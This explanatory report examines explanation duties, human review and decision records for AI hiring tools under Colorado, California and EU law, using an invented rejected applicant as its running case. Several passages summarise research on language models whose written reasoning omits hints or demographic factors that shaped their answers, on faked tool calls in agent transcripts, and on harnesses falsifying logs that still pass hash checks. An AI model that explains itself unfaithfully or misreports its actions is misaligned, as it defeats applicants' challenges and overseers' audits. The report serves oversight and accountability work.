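| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | No, apart from factors behind a credit score | No; names the agency that supplied the report | No |
| Colorado, August draft | Yes | Yes | Only if information was missing |
| Colorado, October draft | No separate duty | Yes | No |
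| California | Partly, through the parameters behind the output | Yes | No |
| GDPR, after Dun & Bradstreet Austria | Yes, as the principles applied to the person's data | Yes | One acceptable way of explaining |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Probably, as "main elements" | Yes | No |

### Whether an accurate explanation is possible

With a points system, anyone can see which entries lowered the applicant's score. A vendor whose tool is a language model might instead ask the model why it gave a score of 58. Researchers have repeatedly found that the model's answer, though fluent, can omit factors that determined the result.

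In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave language models CVs that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or gender. When the prompts contained realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or gender had mattered.

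More encouragingly, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in August 2025 that written reasoning nearly always revealed a hint that took several steps of working to use. In the hiring case, a model that had recorded no degree for an applicant might well mention it. But a slight preference for certain names takes no working, so it could affect the score without appearing in the explanation. Vendors have since replaced the models in all these studies, and newer ones may behave differently.

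The vendor can check the model's own account by entering the correct degree, leaving everything else unchanged and scoring the application again. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the vendor should score each version many times. If the score rises from about 58 to about 80, the missing degree mattered, whatever the model wrote. This test works only for factors that someone thinks to try.

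People are also unreliable at explaining their own choices. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. A recruiter's stated reason for turning down the applicant ranked 12th could be just as wrong as a model's. It would be unfair to demand perfectly accurate explanations only from software, but an employer can rerun software, which it can't do with a recruiter.

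Defenders of explanation duties can fairly reply to the complaint that modern models are too complicated to explain by noting that no law requires a full reconstruction of the model. The Court of Justice rejected formulas and exhaustive descriptions, and Regulation B lets lenders name a factor without describing its effect. A short explanation still has to be accurate, because a wrong one may lead the applicant to correct the wrong thing. Under Colorado's August draft, a deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would have been in breach, so an employer could not have relied on a tool whose vendor was unable to supply those reasons.

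### What a firm can keep secret from the applicant

Colorado lets a deployer withhold trade secrets if it tells the person that it is withholding information. A vendor may also withhold trade secrets from the employer if it discloses the omission. The August draft would also have required the vendor to cite its legal authority and give the employer enough information without revealing the secret. An applicant who receives a notice of withholding has no simple way to test the trade-secret claim, because only the attorney general can enforce the act.

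In the EU, an organisation that claims trade secrecy has to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the organisation's interests against the person's. The Court of Justice also ruled out national laws that exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is better for the applicant, because the organisation doesn't decide whether its own information stays secret, but the process is slow and few people will go to court over a €10 phone contract.

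The sharpest dispute in Colorado is over whether firms should disclose scores. Under the October draft, people who ask for their data receive the final score, rank or prediction as well as the inputs. Crenshaw objected that competitors or fraudsters could use the scores to work out how a model operates, and proposed that firms disclose only the categories of data behind a score.

One applicant's score and CV reveal very little about a model. Someone who collected thousands of scores and CVs could learn much more, so the risk is real for a widely used tool. But Colorado's act already excludes fraud-prevention activities, which weakens the argument about fraud. Crenshaw's alternative would also give the applicant in 34th place only "education" and "work history", which would not help them find a misread diploma.

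Crenshaw's objection about data sources is stronger. The October draft required deployers to name their sources, on the assumption that they knew where their vendors' data came from. A small employer may have no way to trace a data broker's suppliers. This hardly matters in the hiring case, because the applicants supplied the documents themselves.

### Human review in Colorado

Knowing the reason is of limited use unless someone can change the decision. In Colorado, a rejected applicant can correct the facts behind the decision and ask for a human review. The right to correct covers personal data that is factually wrong or materially inaccurate, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant in 34th place can therefore demand that the employer replace "no relevant degree" with the right entry, but not that it raise the score. Under the August draft, if the applicant then asked for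 reconsideration, the employer would have had to repeat the decision-making process with the corrected data.

The statute's definition of "meaningful human review", which Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* also summarises, has five elements:

- The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. An assistant who can only pass complaints on does not qualify.
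- The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. Here that means opening the CV and the diploma, not just checking that the applicant really did come 34th.
- The reviewer must have training for the task.
- The reviewer must not default to the system's output. The statute does not explain how to prove this, and someone who reads the file carefully may still agree with the score.
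- The reviewer must have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it. The vendor does not have to reveal source code or other trade secrets for this purpose.

The last element partly makes up for the lack of a duty to give reasons. Even if the employer doesn't have to tell the applicant why the score was low, its reviewer needs to know the main factors. An employer that has these ready for the reviewer could add them to the rejection letter with little extra work.

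The August draft called for a reviewer who, "whenever feasible", had not made the original decision and did not report to the person who had. The October draft, as Mondaq describes it, allowed external reviewers if the employer stayed accountable and could not influence individual results. It barred ADMT from performing the review but permitted other tools that only organise or summarise the file. These restrictions do not stop the reviewer from looking at the original score first. Automation bias is a good reason to read evidence such as a diploma before looking at the score.

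One example in the August draft seems inconsistent with the statute. A store's tool refuses a shopper a credit card, and the reviewer checks only that the tool worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, without examining the underlying evidence. That may be sensible for a fixed threshold, but the statutory definition requires the reviewer to consider available primary evidence and makes no exception for software that works as designed.

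Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention in a solely automated decision and to contest it. The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation but not to a review. In California, an employer that relies on the hiring exception to the opt-out does not have to offer a human appeal, so an applicant might receive a detailed explanation even though nobody is obliged to reconsider the decision.

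### Deadlines, cost and the chance of success

Delay is a serious problem in hiring. Under the October draft, the employer had 10 days to acknowledge a request for review and 45 days to complete it. If it rejected an applicant on 11 January 2027 and took the full 30 days to send the disclosure, the applicant would receive it on 10 February. An applicant who asked for a review that day might wait until 27 March for a decision. One who first asked for their data, to find out what to challenge, might wait until 11 May.

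By then the employer has almost certainly filled the job. The August draft called for suspending an adverse outcome during a review "where possible", but few employers would hold a vacancy open for months. The reviewer could offer a late interview or consider the applicant for the next vacancy, which would have some value but would not reverse the decision. The same deadlines do less damage in lending, because a bank can approve a loan in May that it refused in January.

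The employer can also refuse a review that is not "commercially reasonable". Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) notes that the statute does not define this phrase. Both drafts instead listed factors, including the size and reversibility of the harm, the value of the available evidence, the cost of the review and the deployer's capacity. They presumed review to be reasonable when the outcome was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. The October draft's examples of such needs were food, shelter and required medical care, so a rejected job applicant would find it hard to use the presumption.

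That applicant still has a good case. According to National Law Review, the adopted rules require an employer that refuses a review because of cost to support the refusal with specific evidence. Reading one CV takes perhaps 15 minutes. If all 77 unsuccessful applicants asked for a review, the employer would need about 19 hours, which would be a noticeable burden for a small firm but not an impossible one. An employer with 50,000 applicants could argue this more convincingly, though it would also have more staff.

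Colorado's act has not taken effect, so nobody knows how often its reviews will change decisions, but appeals in American health insurance offer some evidence. The health-policy organisation KFF found that insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the federal programme mainly for older people, fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. People appealed 11.7% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials appealed.

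Those figures cover all denials, whether or not AI influenced them. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so the figures don't show that 80% of all denials were mistakes. Hiring reviews will probably succeed less often, because an insurer can approve a treatment without refusing another patient, while an employer with one vacancy has to choose between applicants.

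## What the record of a decision must contain

In February, someone reviewing the rejection of the 34th-ranked applicant can still read the CV and the diploma. To find out what went wrong, the reviewer also needs to know what the tool took from those documents in January and what the recruiter did with the score. Nobody can recover that information unless the employer and the vendor recorded it at the time.

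### Why a complete log may not be enough

A log is a list of events that a system writes automatically as it runs. A decision record is everything the employer and the vendor keep about one decision, including what the people involved did. System documentation describes the tool in general, including its purpose, training data, test results and known weaknesses. A review trail links all three, so that an outsider can trace a rejection back to the score, the version of the tool and the tests that version passed.

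A vendor with excellent technical documentation may still lack the records to tell which version of its system scored a particular applicant. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists technical documentation separately from operational logs, version-control records and the history of each model and dataset.

Here is an invented log for the applicant in 34th place:

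| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 January, 14:02:11 | Start scoring application A-061 |
| 8 January, 14:02:13 | Finish reading CV and diploma, no errors |
| 8 January, 14:02:19 | Return score: 58 |
| 8 January, 14:09:40 | Finish ranking 87 applications |
| 11 January, 16:00:05 | Send rejection email |

The log records every system event correctly, but nobody could use it to review the rejection. "No errors" means that the software finished reading the diploma, even if it misread the text. The log leaves out what the software extracted from the diploma, so a reviewer can't see that it missed the degree.

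The most important fact about this rejection is that nobody opened the file, but a log records only what happened. If there is no "open file" entry, the recruiter may never have opened the file, or the software may not log openings. The employer also made the decision to read only 20 files outside the tool, so even a more detailed log from the tool would not include it.

### Reviewability, stage by stage

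Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, based their approach on English administrative law. Courts that review a public body's decision mostly ask whether the process was proper rather than whether the result was right. They check, for instance, whether the official considered the relevant facts, ignored irrelevant ones and didn't hand the decision to someone else. A judge can do this without access to the official's thoughts, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can often assess an automated decision without access to the model's internal workings. The reviewer needs targeted records from four stages of the process.

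*Commissioning* covers the reasons for acquiring the system, any impact assessment, and the purchase. The employer would keep its business case, a description of how it previously screened applicants, and a contract that requires the vendor to supply information. A regulator might learn from these papers that the employer bought the tool to save reading time and always expected to leave most files unread.

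*Model building* covers collecting and preparing data, training the model and testing it. The vendor would record which proxies it chose for things it could not measure, such as managers' ratings for job performance, and which alternatives it rejected. A reviewer would also see here whether the test data included diplomas of the kind the tool later misread.

*Decision-making* covers deployment, everyday use and consequences. The records include staff training, the inputs and outputs, how the software presents information to users, and what follows from each decision. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually occurs, because it often differs from the written procedure. For example, the employer's manual might tell recruiters to consider every application, but a recruiter might stop after 20.

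*Investigation* covers audits and disclosures. The employer would record who examined the process, what they found, what the employer changed as a result, and what information it released and to whom.

This breadth matters in the hiring case because even a perfect explanation of the model would reveal the misread diploma but not the employer's choice to stop at 20 files.

Cobbe and colleagues ask organisations to keep information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to the people likely to need it. Keeping everything would take vast storage, create privacy risks, and bury the useful facts. But the organisation applies this standard to itself, before it knows what will go wrong. An employer could reasonably decide that logging when recruiters open files is excessive, and then be unable to show whether anyone read an application. The approach also does not specify a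 format for the records.

### Ten questions for a single decision

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposed a format for the record of one decision. Brandes means a single document, which is narrower than the decision record as defined above. It is sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only this document and the items it cites can do four things: explain the decision, tell how far to rely on it, re-derive it or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. To make this possible, the document has to answer ten questions:

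1. What did someone claim, and who claimed it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. What material did the decision rest on?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What status resulted, where does it hold and for how long?
7. What does that status not establish?
8. What must stay true for it to hold?
9. Can someone re-derive the decision, and which parts can't they repeat?
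10. Where, and on what grounds, can someone challenge it?

Brandes justifies each question by imagining a document that answers only the other nine and showing that its reader could not do one of the four things. Question 7 is the least familiar and would be very useful in hiring. A recruiter who sees "rejected" next to an applicant's name a year later may take it to mean "unqualified". A note that nobody assessed the applicant's qualifications would prevent that.

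Question 2 limits the proposal to decisions in which something was unsettled. An ordinary log is enough for the rest. The employer might argue that the rejection followed automatically because the applicant ranked 34th and the cut-off was 20. One of Brandes's examples suggests otherwise. In it, a fixed rule flags changes to a clinical trial's registry entry, but the matter still counts as unsettled, partly because people can dispute the choice of rule. An applicant can dispute the choice of cut-off in the same way.

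The decision-maker should also write the record when making the decision. American courts judge a public agency on the grounds it gave at the time and distrust reasons it gives later. If the employer writes down its reason only after a complaint, the reason may be accurate, but nobody can tell it from an excuse. One of Brandes's automatic checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision.

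Brandes also tested how much such checks can catch. A basic format check of 164 deliberately damaged records rejected all 51 that lacked a required section but none of the other 113. It accepted a record whose 19 answer fields were all empty, which gives buyers of compliance software reason to be wary of relying on a format check alone. Because Brandes chose the kinds of damage, these figures do not estimate how well the check would work on real records.

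Real records had similar gaps. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed in an EU database after restricting users' content or accounts. In 18 of them, no text explained why the item broke the rule. On a stricter reading, the number was 24. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. The counts are approximate because a language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its work. Still, they show that making a field compulsory doesn't ensure that platforms provide the information it asks for.

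A sufficient record can describe a wrong decision. If the employer's record has "degree: none found" next to a copy of a diploma, it accurately records a mistake that a reviewer can spot at once. Brandes has not tested whether readers do better with such records, and the three worked examples concern a dataset label, an image and a registry entry, not a person refused a job.

### What the EU and Colorado require

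Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after selling it, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The list does not include helping an affected person challenge a decision, although a good log may do so anyway.

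The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must cover:

- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that produced a match;
- the people who verified the result.

No comparable requirement applies to recruitment, so the vendor decides which events serve the three purposes. The last item on the list would help a rejected applicant a great deal, because it would show whether anyone had checked the score. Buscemi and colleagues derive four record-keeping checks from the act, on operational logs, version control, the history of models and data, and retention, but none covers what a recruiter did with an output.

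Colorado's act requires developers and deployers to keep whatever records are "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance". A developer's records "include" version identifiers, changelogs (lists of what changed between versions), and the documentation and notices of material updates sent to customers. A deployer's records "may include, as applicable" version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of material changes made to reduce risks. A deployer might therefore argue that, unlike a developer, it need not keep a changelog.

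That argument would not help the employer much, because the employer needs the version number to answer applicants' requests. It also needs evidence of what the recruiter saw and did, to describe the tool's role accurately and to rebut the presumption of material influence. The act does not list that evidence, but an employer without it would struggle to prove compliance.

### The logging standards

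Two technical standards are meant to fill in the detail that Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard, covers logging for AI systems in general. The European standard, EN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that providers get a presumption of conformity with the act by following the European standard, not the international one alone.

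Neither the international nor the European standard was final in early June 2026. National bodies voted on a draft of the international standard between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). It had since reached the final-draft stage, and the European text was out for comment. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page, gives the international standard a 2026 date but still marks its European adoption as a final draft, so the international version may have been published by now. TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026) reports that the lack of standards was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

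VDE's summary of the international draft lists routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight as triggers for logging. Log entries contain times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. They also contain error details, including the error code, severity, failed operation, any retries and recovery steps. The draft offers a sample data structure but sets no fixed format.

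The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), groups events by the purpose of logging them, with separate headings for hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and monitoring by the deployer. It also requires providers to keep reassessing which events they log.

These standards would help a vendor find out why its tool crashed. They might do little for the applicant in 34th place, because a tool that misreads a diploma without detecting the mistake logs no error. The trigger for human oversight has a similar weakness, because it records when a recruiter overrides a score but may record nothing when a recruiter never opens the file.

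### The full record for the applicant in 34th place

The values in this table are invented. The "applicant system" is the software in which the employer manages applications.

| Field | Example value | Question it helps answer | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case and decision | Application A-061; no interview; 11 January 2027 | What did the employer decide, and when? | Applicant system |
| Requirement | Relevant degree | What should the tool have looked for? | Hiring manager |
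| Reading rule | "Open the 20 highest-scoring files", 4 January | Who chose the cut-off? | Head of recruitment |
| Documents | Exact copies of the CV, diploma and typed answers | What evidence was available? | Applicant system |
| Extracted facts | Degree: none found | What did the tool take from the documents? | Vendor's tool |
| Version and settings | Tool 4.2.1; dated name of the language model; scoring instructions, version 7 | Which system produced the score? | Vendor's tool |
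| Output | Score 58; 34th of 87; 20th place scored 71 | How far was the applicant from the cut-off? | Vendor's tool |
| Screen | 87 names with ranks and scores; no extracted facts; no warnings | What did the recruiter see? | Applicant system |
| Order | Ranked list first, then files 1 to 20 | Did the recruiter see scores before documents? | Applicant system |
| Time | List: 3 minutes; this file: never opened | Did anyone read the application? | Applicant system |
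| Judgment before the score | None | Did anyone form an independent view? | Recruiter, when the applicant system asks |
| Decision-maker | Recruiter's name; followed the ranking | Who decided, and did they depart from the output? | Recruiter |
| Reason at the time | "Outside the top 20; qualifications not assessed" | Why did the employer reject the applicant? | Recruiter |
| Limits | Does not show that the applicant lacks a degree | What should later readers not conclude? | Recruiter |
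| Conditions | The tool read the documents correctly | What would undermine the decision? | Head of recruitment |
| Repeatability | Version 4.2.1 still available; scores vary between runs | Can anyone repeat the scoring? | Vendor |
| Messages | Notice, 4 January; rejection, 11 January; disclosure, 10 February | What did the employer tell the applicant? | Applicant system |
| Challenge | How to correct data and ask for a review; request of 10 February | Where can the applicant object? | Applicant system |

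The vendor and its tool write only four of the 18 rows, so an employer that relies on the vendor's logs alone will lack most of what a reviewer needs, even if those logs fully comply with Article 12.

The extracted facts are probably the most useful row, and a vendor could easily leave them out. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening pipeline in which software extracts information from a CV, converts it into numbers, compares those with the job description, and produces a shortlist. The diploma error happened at the first step. If the vendor keeps only the CV and the score, a reviewer will see a good application with a bad score and be unable to tell which step failed. A recruiter can also read and check the extracted facts, unlike the long strings of numbers that come next.

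The rows on order and prior judgment depend on how the employer sets up its software. If the applicant system shows the score first, no later record can show what the recruiter would have thought without it. The system could instead hide the score until the recruiter enters "yes", "no" or "unsure" for a file. That would take a few seconds for each of the 20 files and give the employer much better evidence of independent judgment. The entry for the 67 unopened files would always be "none".

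If the log shows that a recruiter had a file open for eight minutes, the recruiter may have read it or may have been away from the desk. An entry showing that a file was never opened is the most reliable, provided that the system logs every opening. These records also track employees at work, so the employer should keep the times at which each file was opened and closed, and leave out keystrokes and webcam images.

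The requirement, the reading rule, the version and the screen layout are the same for all 87 applicants, so the employer can save work by storing them once and linking each record to them. The applicant's rank of 34th is harder to record because it depends on how the other 86 people scored. A reviewer needs the full list of scores to check it, and the employer would have to remove the names before showing that list to the applicant.

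### Why replay is not reconstruction

A vendor that has kept the CV might offer to run it through the tool again. This replay shows what the system produces now, whereas a reconstruction uses stored evidence to establish what it produced in January and what people did next. A replay can't replace a reconstruction, but it can support one, for example by showing that a correct degree entry would have raised the score.

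Many vendors rent a language model from another company and request it by a general name, which the supplier may later assign to a newer version. The format for recording AI agents' work in *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) therefore has separate fields for the model requested and the model actually used, whose name includes a date. The vendor should store that dated name, the settings, the complete text it sent to the model and the complete answer. Once the supplier retires the model, nobody can rerun the scoring, and the stored answer is the only direct evidence of what the model produced. A vendor that runs its own model can also keep a copy of it.

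Punzi and colleagues point out that the vendor remains responsible for complying with the AI Act even if its supplier doesn't provide the technical information it needs. When it signs the contract, a vendor should therefore ask for dated model names and for warning before the supplier withdraws a model.

Random sampling can also change a score. A language model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, so an unchanged model can give the same CV different scores. The vendor should store the randomness settings and, if the supplier offers one, the seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Even with these, an exact repeat is not guaranteed, as the test that Mahale cites showed. If 100 reruns of application A-061 gave scores between 55 and 61, a score of 58 would look typical, but only the stored output would prove that the original score was 58. If the vendor averaged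 several runs to produce the original score, it should keep each of them.

Documents that the tool retrieves can also change, so a link is not enough. If the tool looked up the applicant's university on a web page in January, and the university corrected the page in February, a reviewer who follows the link in March will see the corrected page and not know why the tool missed the degree. The vendor should store the passage as the tool received it, along with its source, the time, and the search that found it. If the search returned nothing, the record should show that too, because it may explain the low score.

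The recruiter cannot repeat the original judgment, because they now know about the complaint and may remember the case differently. Brandes's ninth question allows for this. A record can state that the scoring is roughly repeatable and the recruiter's judgment is not, which is better than letting the reader assume the whole decision was a calculation.

### Records of AI agents

The hiring tool could instead be an agent that starts a second agent to look up the diploma in an outside database and a third to assign the score. A log of only the original application and the final score would then omit nearly everything that mattered to the decision, including the result of the diploma lookup.

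The principle of auditability for agents is that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. The developer has to build logging that captures inputs, each tool call with its exact parameters, the results, and the agent's written reasoning, including plans it rejected. The deployer adapts the logging to its own use. Whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents, which in the hiring case is the vendor, has to keep the records linked when work passes between agents or companies.

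The written reasoning is worth keeping, but only as evidence of what the model wrote. A reviewer should give more weight to the search the agent sent and the answer it received.

Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, designed their format for agents that write code. They note that a code repository shows what changed but not which agent changed it, which model and tools the agent used, or whether a person reviewed the change. The format has two layers. A *session log* covers one run of one agent and contains its prompts, reasoning, tool calls and replies in order. If another agent started the run, the log can identify the parent session. *Process evidence* is a signed statement that identifies one outcome and lists the session logs that contributed to it. It also lists the tools, the policies and other material supplied to the agents, the person accountable and any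 reviewers.

The link to the outcome is the most valuable part of the record. Without it, an investigator may have thousands of transcripts and no way to find the three that affected application A-061. Linking is easier in hiring than in programming because an employer can assign the application number at the start and pass it to every agent. In programming, the identifier of the finished change often doesn't exist when the first agent starts work.

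The format would need some changes for high-stakes decisions. The field for the accountable person is required, but those for the reviewers, the parent session and the model actually used are optional. A blank under "reviewers" in the record for the applicant in 34th place could mean that no human reviewed the result or that nobody filled in the field, so an employer should require an explicit "none" when there were no reviewers. The format is also designed for one outcome per process, but a single ranking session affects all 87 applicants, so each of their records would have to refer to the same session log.

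The database should also keep its own record of the diploma search. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated. An investigator can discover that the agent logged a search the database never received only by comparing the two records. Kainan and Hershman describe the components of their system but report no results from running it, so its cost and reliability are unknown.

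Splitting a hiring tool into several agents would probably not reduce the vendor's duties. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat linked systems as one system for high-risk classification if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The logging duty would then presumably cover every agent in the chain, including the one that searched for the diploma.

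## Whether the record can be trusted, kept and inspected

The record for application A-061 helps only if it is accurate, still exists when someone complains, and can be inspected by someone who can act on it. The employer and the vendor write nearly all of it, even though a complaint about the rejection would be against them.

A record has *integrity* if nobody has altered its entries since the software wrote them. It is *complete* if no entry is missing. Financial auditors similarly check both that each recorded sale took place and that the company recorded every sale. Cryptography makes integrity easy to test, but it can't establish completeness.

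### Three entries in a hash chain

A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the software computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Input to the hash | Hash |
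|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 January, 14:02: tool returns score of 58 for A-061 | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 11 January, 15:30: recruiter opens ranked list | Entry 2 and 7c1e | a940 |
| 3 | 11 January, 16:00: system sends rejection | Entry 3 and a940 | 03bd |

Suppose someone at the vendor later changes the score from 58 to 48. Entry 1 no longer produces 7c1e, which reveals the change unless the vendor also recomputes all three hashes. That takes a fraction of a second and makes the new chain consistent. The change can then be detected only if an outsider already has the original final hash, 03bd. A digital signature doesn't remove the need for that outside copy, because the vendor has the signing key and can sign the new chain too.

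Many systems arrange the hashes in a tree instead. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left, and signs it. With three entries, it pairs the first two and pairs the third with a copy of itself. To prove that entry 1 is in the log, the vendor supplies the hash of entry 2 and the hash of the other pair, and an auditor uses these and entry 1 to recompute the root. For a log of 87 entries, seven hashes are enough, so an auditor could check one applicant's entry without seeing the other 86.

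If the tool had flagged the diploma as hard to read and the vendor's software had discarded the warning without logging it, all three entries would still be true, the chain intact and the signature valid. The log would be missing the most useful fact about the case, and no check on the log alone could reveal the omission.

### Receipts for individual decisions

A computer usually holds new data in memory for a moment before writing it to disk, so a crash can erase a log entry after the decision has gone out. The prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) deals with this by issuing a signed receipt for each decision. The receipt identifies the record and shows whether it had reached the disk. The prototype then groups records into trees and signs each root together with a hash of the previous signed statement.

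On an Apple M4 Pro computer, the prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second when it didn't wait for the disk and about 240 when it did. The typical delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. That slowdown would be a serious drawback for a busy payment network, but at 240 requests a second an employer could store receipts for 87 applicants in under half a second and for 50,000 in about three and a half minutes. An employer or vendor therefore can't plausibly cite speed as a reason for not keeping durable hiring records.

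If the employer gave each applicant a receipt, an applicant could later demand the matching record, and the employer could not delete it unnoticed. Receipts would still not reveal the discarded warning, because the software never created a record for it. Beshane acknowledges that an operator can also suppress records before sealing them, or keep two versions of the history and show each to different people. A receipt also doesn't prove that the model ran correctly.

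### What a signed log can never prove

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that the gap is a matter of logic and that better cryptography won't close it. Take the claim "the tool gave no warning about any of the 87 applications". The argument, applied to hiring, runs as follows:

1. In one possible history, the tool gave no warnings. In another, it gave one and the vendor's software dropped it.
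2. The vendor's log contains the same entries, hashes and signatures in both histories.
3. An auditor who reads only that log must reach the same verdict in both.
4. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, so either definite verdict could be wrong.
5. The auditor can therefore only answer "undecidable".

The proof assumes that the vendor may omit events but never invents them. If the vendor could also invent events, the auditor's position would only be worse. Disproving a claim is easier, since one authenticated warning would be enough.

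Zhao's remedy is a second record that the audited party doesn't write, kept at a point that every relevant action has to pass through. In the main example, which is constructed, a company's AI agent logs three external emails with attachments. The log is signed and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway shows four such emails. The auditor still can't conclude that the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account. Before looking at any records, the auditor and the company should also agree on the exact policy, the actions and period covered, who writes each record, and what would count as proof.

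### Tests of a second writer

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on AI agents that write code. The software that runs such an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the log. In all sixteen agent frameworks they examined, only the harness wrote the log. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its log in 28 runs. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in the other 14, and the chain passed its check every time.

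Omissions also happened without any tampering, so an incomplete log does not prove bad faith. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar problem left gaps in 19 of 28 logs in one set of runs. Across all the harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

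Comparing a log with a second record detected alterations more reliably than reading the log carefully. A panel of people flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of clean ones, and the best AI reader flagged 49% and 5%. Dai and colleagues then kept a separate ledger of the traffic between harness and model and compared it with the log. On runs where they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records.

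The experiment used short programming tasks in a controlled setting, but the method should transfer well to the vendor's part of a hiring decision. The company that supplies the language model could keep its own copy of each answer, including the discarded warning. In the experiment, the provider's stored copies matched the ledger exactly. The method is less useful for the recruiter's part, because no second computer records whether a person read a file carefully.

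### People who expect an inspection

In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. Twenty-three said employees had tried to evade or resist record-keeping. One described colleagues who made mass changes to information to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit. But others said staff had become more careful, and 50 of the 58 who saw changes in their organisation called them positive.

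The survey doesn't show how common falsification is. Brandes cites it as evidence that some respondents saw colleagues adjust or falsify records, but Chappidi and colleagues list most of those tactics as things people *may* do. The report of the mass changes is the only clear account of manipulation.

An independent copy from before the audit would have exposed that manipulation, because it would differ from the version the auditors saw. Comparing the two would not reveal that a recruiter had opened files without reading them, because both would correctly show the files as open.

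Reducing the motive to fake opening times may work better here. Nearly half of the respondents said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and some described colleagues who became depressed, less focused or less active at work. A recruiter who expects a bad appraisal for leaving 67 files unopened has a reason to click through them. If the employer promises to use opening times only for reviewing decisions, the recruiter has less reason to fake them, though a regulator can still ask why nobody read the files.

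### How long to keep the record

| Rule | What it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Automatic logs under the provider's control | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Automatic logs under the deployer's control | The same |
| Colorado, deployers | Records needed to show compliance | Three years from the decision |
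| Colorado, developers | Records needed to show compliance | Three years from the creation of the record |
| California civil rights rules on employment | Applications and automated-decision data | Four years from the record or the decision, whichever is later |
| US federal employment rules | Applications and other hiring records | One year, or until the case ends if someone files a charge |
| US Regulation B, consumer credit | Applications and the information used to assess them | 25 months after the lender notifies the applicant |
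| Medicare Advantage | Insurers' books and records | Ten years |

The EU's six-month requirement for keeping logs is much shorter than the ten years for which Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation. A regulator in 2032 could read how a vendor tested its tool in 2027 but find no record of how the tool treated any applicant. Privacy is the main reason for the difference, because the logs, unlike the documentation, contain information about people.

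The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can demand erasure, but an employer can refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for legal claims. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is subject to other law, particularly data protection law, so it doesn't justify keeping everything for years.

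Colorado law favours keeping job applicants' records. The state's general privacy law excludes applicants, and the Colorado General Assembly lifted that exclusion for the right to correct data but not for the right to delete it. In California, applicants can ask a business to delete their data, but the business may keep what another law requires it to keep.

### The 87 applications, with dates

The employer sent the rejections on 11 January 2027. In Colorado, it must keep the records until at least 11 January 2030, and in California until 11 January 2031. The federal one-year rule therefore adds nothing in either state unless someone files a charge.

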